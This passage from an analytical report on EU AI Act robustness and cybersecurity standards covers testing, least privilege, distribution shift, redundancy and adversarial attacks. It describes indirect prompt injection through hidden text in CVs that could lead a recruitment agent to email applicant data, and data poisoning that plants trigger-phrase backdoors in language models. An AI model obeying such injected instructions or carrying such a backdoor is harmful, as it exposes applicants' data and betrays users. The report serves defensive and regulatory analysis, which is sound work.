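Direct and indirect prompt injection each have their own definition. White text hidden in a CV fits the definition of indirect injection well. It fits the draft's definition of an adversarial example less well, because that definition requires a small change to a typical input, and the hidden text could run to several paragraphs.

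However, the subsection on threats related to generative AI models, including large language models, is only about a page long. The table of contents lists prevention, detection and so on separately for the older kinds of attack, but not for these threats. Providers of agents may therefore find less detailed guidance than providers of image classifiers, even though agents can do more damage when an attack succeeds.

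### What a test has to specify

Clause 11 covers testing, including tests for resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests, confidentiality tests and *red-team* tests, in which people try to break the system much as real attackers would. It also covers which life-cycle events trigger testing. Replacing the language model inside an agent would be a sensible trigger, since results for the old model may not hold for the new one.

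The part on adversarial testing has a subsection on what the attacker is assumed to know. An outsider may only be able to submit CVs and see who gets an interview. A better-informed attacker may have a copy of the model and know exactly how its filter works. A filter that stops nearly all of the outsider's attempts can stop very few of the informed attacker's, as happened with most of the twelve published defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester states what the attacker knew.

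Another subsection covers acceptance criteria, which determine what result counts as a pass. If testers submit 200 CVs with hidden instructions and the tool follows the instructions in 4 of them, the attack success rate is 2%. That rate might be tolerable if the tool only suggests a ranking and a recruiter reads every CV, but it would be far too high if the tool could email the whole applicant database to a stranger.

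If 200 attack attempts all fail, testers can rule out success rates much above 1.5% with reasonable confidence, but they cannot conclude that the rate is zero. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, the probability that all 200 would fail is 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result also applies only to attacks like the ones they tried.

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. The subsection on acceptance criteria shares a page with four other headings, so it is probably too short to give numerical limits for every kind of system. Many providers will presumably have to set their own limits.

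The European Commission's review of standards could also affect the quality of the tests. Its checklist requires standards to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests to be reproducible and objectively verifiable. A fixed collection of attacks meets these conditions easily, because two laboratories can run it and compare results. Red teaming meets them less easily, because different teams may find quite different weaknesses in the same system. If the reviewers applied the checklist rigidly, they would favour the tests that reveal least about how well a system resists a determined attacker. A standard could partly avoid this by fixing the attacker's knowledge, time and access while leaving the choice of attack open.

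### When a provider may do something else

The introduction to prEN 18282 sets out four principles for applying the standard. Under the third, a provider can use alternative measures if a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", but must justify them in the technical documentation. The drafters' reason is that security techniques for AI are still developing and are not equally mature or available for every type of system.

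This flexibility makes sense for prompt injection, because no known technique reliably stops a language model from following a stranger's instructions. A provider could reasonably argue that it removed the agent's ability to email applicants' files because it cannot prevent every injection. Removing that ability would often protect applicants better than adding another filter.

The same principle could also excuse weak protection. The provider initially decides what is reasonably attainable and, for most uses listed in Annex III, also carries out the conformity assessment itself. An authority might not review the justification until something has gone wrong. A provider that called a measure unattainable when it was only expensive would take a legal risk, but the applicants would bear the consequences in the meantime.

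### Where least privilege is written down

The draft's stated scope is limited to AI-specific cybersecurity. Conventional requirements for the surrounding computer infrastructure still apply, but the draft does not cover them. It has no normative references, so complying with it does not require following any other standard. An annex recommends including AI in a company's information security management, but it is informative and therefore not binding.

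It is unclear whether the draft standard prEN 18282 covers an email account with more access than the agent needs, just as it is unclear whether such an account counts as an AI-specific vulnerability under Nolte and colleagues' test. A provider could treat the excess access as an ordinary account management problem, outside the standard. But the draft's definition of a model flaw includes weaknesses in configuration, and configuration includes the integration settings that influence how a model behaves. Removing an unnecessary email tool would also fit the definition of a control, since it limits the consequences of an attack. A careful provider will therefore include tool permissions, although the draft still leaves room to argue for excluding them.

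If the standard left them out, the legal duty would still apply, because Article 15(5) covers a system's vulnerabilities in general. But the presumption of conformity would not extend to anything the standard omits, so the provider would have to justify the agent's access without that presumption.

For many providers, the most relevant text on access is Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act, because meeting that law's essential requirements can count towards compliance with Article 15. Annex I requires products to be secure by default, protect against unauthorised access, limit their attack surfaces and process only the data they need for their intended purpose, though it does not use the term "least privilege". The rule on unauthorised access helps little against a hijacked agent, because the agent logs in with valid credentials. The limits on attack surface and data are more useful because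 they give providers a reason to leave out tools and records the agent does not need.

The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as a set of generic principles for managing a product's security from design to decommissioning, with more than 30 other standards in preparation. The Act also covers cloud services that support a product's functions, such as remote management of a smart lock. However, it excludes medical devices, and a recruitment tool that runs entirely on its provider's website may not count as part of a covered product, so some high-risk systems cannot use this route.

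ETSI, the third European standards body, addresses AI systems more directly in EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems and grew out of a British government code of practice. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, the standard requires developers and operators to grant it only the permissions its functions need and to assess the risks of those permissions. The standard is not part of JTC 21's work on the Commission's request for AI Act standards, so following it does not in itself create a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

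The plainest statement of least privilege is in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control AC-6 allows users, and processes acting on their behalf, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. An AI agent is such a process, so the control applies to it without special wording for AI. An optional extension stops chosen software from running with higher privileges than the person using it. An agent that inherited all of a recruiter's rights would satisfy the extension but could still breach the basic control, because booking an interview does not require the right to delete applicants' files.

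NIST proposed *overlays* for AI systems in August 2025. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular kind of system. The proposal included separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. These overlays should help an organisation work out an agent's "assigned tasks", which are harder to identify than those of an employee with a job description.

These documents do not specify how often permissions should change. EN 304 223 ties permissions to a system's functions, and AC-6 ties them to assigned tasks. A recruitment agent that sometimes emails candidates could arguably satisfy both with permanent email access, even though it doesn't need email to summarise a CV. Strict least privilege would remove the email tool for that request. Neither document clearly requires this, but it would be an important protection if the CV contained a hidden instruction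 to send an email.

MeriTalk (2026) reported on an October conference where Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that agents should get minimal privileges and should not automatically inherit those of the employees using them. Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal recommended dividing work among several agents, each with only the access its actions need, and placing controls outside the model. These were panel remarks, not official guidance, and Fernandez's company sells security products. His advice is still sound, because a control outside the model keeps working when the model has been fooled.

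The panel disagreed about human oversight. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection wanted a person to always be involved, while Rojas doubted that agencies had enough staff for this and preferred restricted privileges with continuous monitoring. If Rojas is right about staffing, an agent's permissions matter more, because there will often be nobody to stop a bad action.

### How far the standards have got

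CEN and CENELEC submitted prEN 18282 to public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment, on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date of 27 August 2025 in the draft's catalogue record. As of June 2026, the record showed no later stage and gave 12 January 2027 as the publication date. National standards bodies must vote on the text before then. After publication, the Commission must still review and cite the standard before it brings a presumption of conformity.

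Standards for robustness are further behind. The German standards body DIN lists the relevant projects in the prEN 18229 series, *AI trustworthiness framework*. Work on Part 2, which covers accuracy and robustness, began on 9 September 2025 and led to a draft dated January 2027, about sixteen months later. Work on Part 5, which covers robustness alone, began only on 4 August 2026, according to DIN. If Part 5 takes as long, its draft will appear in December 2027, the month when Article 15 starts to apply to Annex III systems. The draft would still need comments, a vote and the Commission's review.

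It is not obvious from the titles why robustness needs two parts. The drafters may intend to move most of the subject into Part 5. If so, providers who rely on Part 2 will find less material there than its title suggests.

The European Commission examined all the draft standards in February 2025, and about a dozen officials commented on them. Its main concerns were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fit together, and their structure and scope. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delays and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The AI Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications". It had no plans to do so at that point, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

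### Who writes the standards, and who can watch

The experts in JTC 21 make decisions with legal consequences, such as what counts as adequate testing, and outsiders can see little of how they make them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained about this to the European Ombudsman and also objected to the influence of large technology companies. Euronews (2025) reported the organisation's finding that 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society.

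The Commission replied by citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Corporate Europe Observatory's count leaves 45% for everyone outside companies and consultancies, so the two counts differ less than they seem to. Part of the remaining difference may come from how each count classifies consultants and independent experts. Neither count measures influence over the text, and a company that pays someone to attend every meeting probably has more influence than a charity whose expert comes when she has time.

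The Commission also defends the role of industry, arguing that companies have much of the technical knowledge the work needs and will be the main users of the standards. It rejected the complainant's suggestion of applying the rules for its own expert groups, because their ban on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that provide AI systems. This is a fair objection to copying those rules whole, but a weaker one to publishing the experts' affiliations, which would let readers see the conflicts without excluding anyone.

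The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited. It also argues that disclosing these documents would damage the standards bodies' commercial interests. It added that it holds no record of the experts' affiliations, and that the standards bodies' online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

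The Commission attached a separate answer from CEN and CENELEC to its reply. Their internal rules restrict working documents to participating organisations, but anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry. They also pointed to a public website and a newsletter for the AI standards, which they said went beyond their usual practice. Readers can learn from a newsletter what the committee is doing, but not why it chose one acceptance criterion over a stricter one, and that choice is already in the draft by the time of the public enquiry.

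In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) stated that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how the standards bodies produce them. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted a duty to monitor the process in detail, as an earlier court ruling requires, and reported that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. It still considers the standards bodies responsible for the technical content.

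The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied and noted in a letter of 30 April 2026 that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency around the development of the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission has not publicly answered that request so far.

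The Commission had already proposed a new Standardisation Regulation on 6 October. According to Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), the regulation would increase transparency, make some standards free to read and cut the average time to develop a standard from about six years to four. The European Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal, so it will probably come too late to change how JTC 21 drafts the first AI standards.

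## Robustness to faults, changed conditions and feedback loops

A high-risk AI system can fail without anyone attacking it. A hospital may buy a new scanner whose images make a diagnostic model less accurate, or a credit-scoring model may be trained only on customers the bank accepted. Article 15(4) covers these failures, but the European standards on robustness are unfinished, so providers have to judge from the available evidence which protections work.

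### Measuring the effect of changed conditions

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data it was trained on. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a new X-ray machine that changes how the images look.

The usual measure of robustness, the drop in accuracy from ordinary to shifted data, can rank a less accurate model higher. Suppose model A is right in 90% of cases on ordinary data and 80% at a new hospital, while model B falls from 97% to 83%. Model A counts as more robust because it loses 10 points and model B loses 14, but model B makes fewer mistakes at the new hospital.

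*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) proposes *effective robustness*, a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy expected from its performance on ordinary data. For example, models with 90% ordinary accuracy might typically reach 78% after the shift, and models with 97% might typically reach 85%. If model A drops from 90% to 80% and model B drops from 97% to 83%, A scores +2 points and B scores −2. A researcher would want to know how the developers trained model A, but a hospital choosing between the two should still buy model B because it is more accurate on the shifted data.

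Formal methods can give stronger assurance against small disturbances. They aim to prove mathematically that a model's output keeps a stated property, such as staying the same when a sensor reading is off by up to 2%. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* covers how to select and apply these methods for neural networks. A proof covers only the changes specified in advance, so it is less useful for unforeseen changes such as a new type of scanner.

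### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital software, released a model that warns staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUROC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis prediction model, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients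 with alerts to find one case.

Distribution shift explains only part of this gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, so the model learned partly to predict what doctors had already noticed. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. The model also performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external tests of the model.

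Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. The new version performed better than the old one at every site. Local tuning may have helped, but Epic had also changed the type of model and fixed problems in its earlier method, so the study can't separate these effects.

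To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
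| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

The best site depends on the metric. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, but a larger share of Oregon's alerts are correct because sepsis is more common there, even though Oregon's model flags patients without sepsis three times as often. A provider could truthfully advertise either figure, and a buyer with an unusual patient population might learn little from it.

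The thresholds are a good reason to test locally. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. The study also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, and they made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower a 60% detection rate to about 42%.

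### Monitoring after release

A good local test result can go out of date. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. All four got worse, even though nobody changed the models or their thresholds.

The first sign was usually a loss of *calibration*, the match between predicted and actual risk. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them will have the outcome. Kopanitsa measured this with the calibration slope, which is ideally 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme. In a system that predicts which patients will deteriorate, the slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 in the first six months and to 0.71 later. AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 and then 0.78, so a hospital that monitored only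 AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The model still ranked patients fairly well, but the threshold in a rule such as "call a doctor above 20%" no longer corresponded to the same actual risk as at release.

Measuring either figure requires knowing the patients' outcomes, which took up to eight weeks for one of the systems, whereas missing and late inputs are visible immediately. In Kopanitsa's data, these input problems were more strongly associated with the loss of calibration than changes in patient demographics were, and they tended to appear before or alongside it. This makes them promising early warnings, but the evidence comes from a single author and organisation, and a hospital can't work out from an association how many false alarms to expect.

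Few hospitals seem to monitor this closely. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes the monitoring of radiology AI as often manual and reactive, relying on complaints and occasional audits. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting thresholds in advance for when to investigate and when to suspend a system. It also advises finding the cause of a decline before retraining. Retraining would be a poor response if, for example, the decline came from a laboratory feed that had started arriving late.

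### Redundancy and shared errors

Redundancy, the one technique that Article 15(4) names, helps only if the backup works when the main component fails. Suppose that two components each fail with probability *p*, and that the correlation between their failures is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always fail together. The probability that both fail is then:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that both components fail if their failures are independent, and the second is the probability that shared failures add. If *p* is 1%, both fail 0.01% of the time when they are independent. When ρ is 0.3, both fail about 0.31% of the time, so the backup makes total failure about three times rarer instead of a hundred times.

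The system must also detect when the first component has failed. This is harder for a wrong prediction than for a dead sensor, because a wrong prediction looks much like a right one. Designers therefore often run three or more versions of a program and take a majority vote, a method called *N-version programming*. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

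*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, running 48 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The paper traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the possible groups had no failures.

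Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved under 30% of the possible gain. Much of the difference between the two studies may come from how they measured success. Ron and colleagues averaged the number of failures, which can fall sharply when one very bad program is outvoted, while Nogueira and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if it passed every test.

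Those experiments concern programs that AI models wrote. Many high-risk systems would use the models themselves as components, and the models' errors also overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A provider that pairs the two best models on the market may therefore get less protection than it expects.

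Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, their analysis implies an error correlation of about 0.65. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers used human ratings as the correct answers, and a mistaken human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. They then simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, if the rankings had been random and unrelated. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% isn't a count of mistakes, but applying to more employers still protects a candidate less than one might hope.

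In forecasting, too, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three leading companies on 568 questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Voting can even make results worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select that answer. Part of the loss probably comes from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones. Better weights might help. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) reports gains under severe shift from a method that chooses weights to account for changed conditions, though the method still relies on models that can all fail together.

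Redundancy is therefore most useful against faults that strike components separately, such as a broken server. A different kind of backup protects better against a model's own mistakes than a second similar model does. Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines suggest switching to fixed rules or a person. Fixed rules don't inherit errors from the model's training data, but a faulty blood-pressure sensor would give both the rules and the model wrong readings.

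### Abstention and fallback to a person

A system can also use *selective classification*, answering only when the model's confidence is above a threshold and passing the remaining cases to a person. *Coverage* is the share of cases the system answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should lower the error rate among the answered cases.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 80 wrong. The system passes the 200 scans with the lowest confidence to a radiologist, and these include 50 of the errors. The model's error rate on the remaining 800 scans is 3.75% (30 errors), down from 8% on the full set, and its coverage, the share of scans it handles without the radiologist, is 80%.

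Now suppose a new scanner doubles the errors to 160, and the model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The radiologist reads the 200 scans with the lowest confidence, but they contain only about a fifth of the errors, or 32. The model gets 128 of the other 800 wrong, which is 16%, the same error rate as if she had read none.

A model's confidence can be high when its answer is wrong because the model calculates both from the same learned patterns. If the new scanner makes healthy tissue resemble the tumours in the training data, the model classifies the tissue as a tumour with high confidence.

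Experiments have found this effect in several settings. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite and aerial images. As the shift grew more severe, the accuracy gained by abstaining on the least confident 10% of cases fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models abstaining reduced accuracy. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), which included a cancer-detection test with images from a different hospital system, found that abstention got worse at separating easy cases from hard ones as shifts grew. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, made the confidence figures more realistic but didn't improve the system's choice of which cases to answer. Missing information can have a similar effect. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Google's Gemini model was only slightly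 less confident when it saw a third as many frames of a video.

Other scores may work better than ordinary confidence. *Robustness quantification* (2025) uses scores that reflect how far a classifier's learned probabilities could be off before its prediction would change. These scores worked better under shift and with small training sets, but their performance also dropped considerably in the most extreme case. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) reports improvements from other selection rules on image and language tasks. But no score can solve the problem in general. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee against arbitrary shifts requires either assumptions about the shift or a willingness to abstain.

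The evidence supports abstention when new cases resemble the ones on which the provider set the threshold. Otherwise the system needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. For example, the system could refuse images from a scanner it has not been tested with, or stop when too many inputs are missing. Some theoretical work lets a system reject a whole batch of data that looks unlike its training data. These results come from benchmarks or theory, so they don't show how well deferral works in a busy clinic, where the person who takes over may have little time.

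### Feedback loops

A *feedback loop* arises when a system's outputs affect the data it later receives. For example, a bank that uses a credit scorer finds out whether accepted applicants repay, but never learns whether those it rejected would have. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem.

Suppose a bank rejects any group with an estimated default rate above 10%. The true rate among freelancers is 5%, but by bad luck 3 of the first 20 freelancers default, which gives an estimate of 15%. The bank stops lending to freelancers, so it gets no new data about them and never discovers its mistake. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because if a risky group looks safe at first, the bank lends to it, sees the defaults and raises its estimate. Over time, the remaining errors will mostly be unfair rejections, which the bank cannot detect from its own records.

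Article 15(4) addresses feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. Nolte and colleagues point out that a fixed model can also change its surroundings, and that the provider may then have to act under the general accuracy requirement in Article 15(1). Periodic retraining on the bank's own records would also produce the freelancer problem, but more slowly.

Lenders often try to correct for missing outcomes with *reject inference*, which estimates how rejected applicants would have behaved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes versions that reweight the accepted cases or extrapolate from them. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi (2019) used a model to label some of the rejected applicants and then trained a scorer on the enlarged data. This method beat earlier ones on a real credit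 data set. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) recommends labelling with a different type of model, so that the scorer doesn't learn from its own biases.

Reject inference works only to the extent that accepted applicants resemble rejected ones. In the example, the bank's records on freelancers consist of 20 unlucky cases, so any method that extrapolates from them is likely to repeat the error.

Collecting new outcomes is more reliable. If 5,000 applicants fall below the cut-off, the bank could lend to 100 of them at random and give each of them a weight of 50 in the training data. If 12 default, the estimated default rate for the whole rejected group is 12%, with a plausible range of about 7% to 20%. The bank loses money on the defaults, and the borrowers who default may end up worse off than if it had turned them down. Small loans would limit the harm to both.

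Sampling is easier for other systems. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could read a random selection of the X-rays that an AI system has classed as normal. Recruiters could do the same with CVs that a ranking tool placed near the bottom. This would catch obvious mistakes, but the employer would learn only what recruiters think of those candidates, not how well the candidates would have done the job.

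Medical alerts create a harder problem because they can change the outcome they predict. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the records will show a false alarm, and a model that learns from those records may stop warning about similar patients. Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by whether staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, and the new model's alerts were live during the study, so some alerts may have prompted the orders that later made them look correct. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first appeared to suspect sepsis, the AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90. That check addresses alerts that came after clinicians suspected sepsis, but it can't remove the effect of alerts that caused the suspicion. A hospital could measure that effect by running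 the model silently before switching on its alerts.

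## Attacks on training data, models and inputs

A diagnostic model can fail by accident when a hospital buys a new scanner. An attacker can make it fail with a much smaller change to an image, or by tampering with the training data or the model file long before anyone takes a scan. The attacks listed in Article 15(5) differ mainly in what the attacker must control, which also determines where a defence can go. A few defences come with mathematical guarantees, but these are limited in scope. prEN 18282 acknowledges that its measures cannot guarantee protection against every attack.

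### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

To use an adversarial example, an attacker must control the system's input. The strongest attacks also require a copy of the model. During training, software calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the model's error. An attacker with a copy can use nearly the same calculation to find how to adjust each pixel of an input image to increase the error.

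RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, tests how well image classifiers withstand altered inputs. One of its tests uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which people barely notice. An ordinary model in the ranking correctly classifies 94.78% of the unaltered photographs and 0.0% of the altered ones.

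*Adversarial training* is the main defence. At each training step, the software searches for the permitted change to each photograph that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to classify the altered photograph correctly. In symbols, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average over the training data of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), where no value in δ exceeds ε

Here x is the photograph, y its correct class, δ the attacker's change, ε the limit on that change and L the error. With a ten-step search, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation, because the software runs the model ten extra times for every adjustment to its weights.

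The best model on RobustBench comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and its training data included 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it in first place. The model correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered photographs and 73.71% of attacked ones. Adversarial training has improved a lot since the 2018 paper that established it, which reached 44.04% on attacked photographs, but the best model still gets more than a quarter of them wrong. With 100 classes instead of ten, the top model on RobustBench correctly classifies only 42.66% of attacked photographs.

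The defence MeanSparse scores 75.28% under RobustBench's standard set of attacks, which would put it first in the ranking. When evaluators adapted an attack to the component that MeanSparse adds, its accuracy fell to 73.10%. Four other defences, published in 2019 and 2020, did far worse, scoring between 0% and 1.4%. According to RobustBench, defences that merely obstruct the attacker's calculation rarely make a model more robust unless they come with a proof of robustness. The model's weak spots remain, and an attacker can find them with a different search.

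Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs. The figures above suggest a loss of about one point (94.78% against 93.68%), but the ordinary model is much smaller and was trained without synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended models with ordinary ones. Among exact architecture matches, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points on its 100-class version and 8.5 points on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The real loss on ImageNet may be larger, because Bunzel used ordinary models trained with the original recipes rather than the improved ones.

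An 8-point loss in accuracy would mean 80 more mistakes in every 1,000 scans. If only the hospital's staff and machines can alter the scans, patients would probably be better off with the ordinary model and tighter access controls. The defence makes more sense where strangers supply the images, such as when people photograph their own identity documents.

The results also depend on which changes the attacker is allowed to make to the input. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network's accuracy under attack fell from 46.95% to 11.48% when the limit on changes rose from 8 steps to 32. *Auto-ART* (2026) argues for testing several kinds of limit, such as a small change to every pixel or a large change to a few, because a model can do well under one and badly under another.

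For many high-risk systems, neither kind of limit describes what an attacker can do. A loan applicant can overstate her income by any amount, but she cannot easily alter her repayment history. The provider of a credit scorer has to work out which fields an applicant can falsify, and how easily, before a robustness figure is meaningful.

### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

A better attack may still defeat a model that has had adversarial training. *Randomised smoothing* can rule out every successful attack within a certain distance of the original input. The system makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer.

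Let pA be the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that no change smaller than the following radius can alter the system's answer:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 0.9 it gives about 1.28, and for 0.1 about −1.28. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

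The proof works because moving an image by a distance r only partly changes which noisy copies are likely. In the worst case, pA falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and pB rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). In the example, a move of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations, so both probabilities reach 0.5. Any smaller move, in any direction, leaves the original answer the most likely.

The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. An attacker could change a single colour value by the full 0.64. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph equally, each can change by about 3 steps out of 255, well below the 8 steps in the RobustBench test. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, changing every value equally allows less than half a step for each.

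More noise can increase the radius, but it lowers accuracy by making the images harder to classify. The system must also estimate the probabilities from a finite number of copies. A provider can use 1 − pA in place of pB, which gives the simpler formula R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains. Suppose that σ is 0.5, all the copies get the same answer and the provider accepts a 0.1% risk of overestimating pA. With 1,000 copies, the largest radius it can certify is about 1.2. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times the computation but raises that radius only to about 1.9.

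Even a large radius leaves out a good deal:

- The answer may be stable and wrong. If the model takes a tumour for healthy tissue in nearly every noisy copy, the certificate covers the mistake.
- Each certificate applies to one image, and it holds with high probability, not certainty.
- A rotated image or a sticker over part of it can lie far outside the radius, although a person would still recognise what it shows.
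- The proof takes the model as given, so it offers no protection against poisoned training data.

Other methods give proofs that do not depend on chance. One 2020 model on RobustBench has such a proof for 32.24% of the test photographs at the full 8 steps. But the model classifies only 44.73% of the unaltered photographs correctly, which is too inaccurate for most uses.

### How much poison an attacker needs

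In data poisoning, the attacker controls some of the training data and nothing else. The usual aim is a *backdoor*, which makes the model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the input and behave normally otherwise. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

Researchers used to describe data poisoning attacks by the share of the training data the attacker controls, which suggested that larger models would be safer because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The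 backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The poisoning attack succeeded in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack was almost equally effective on the largest and smallest models, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

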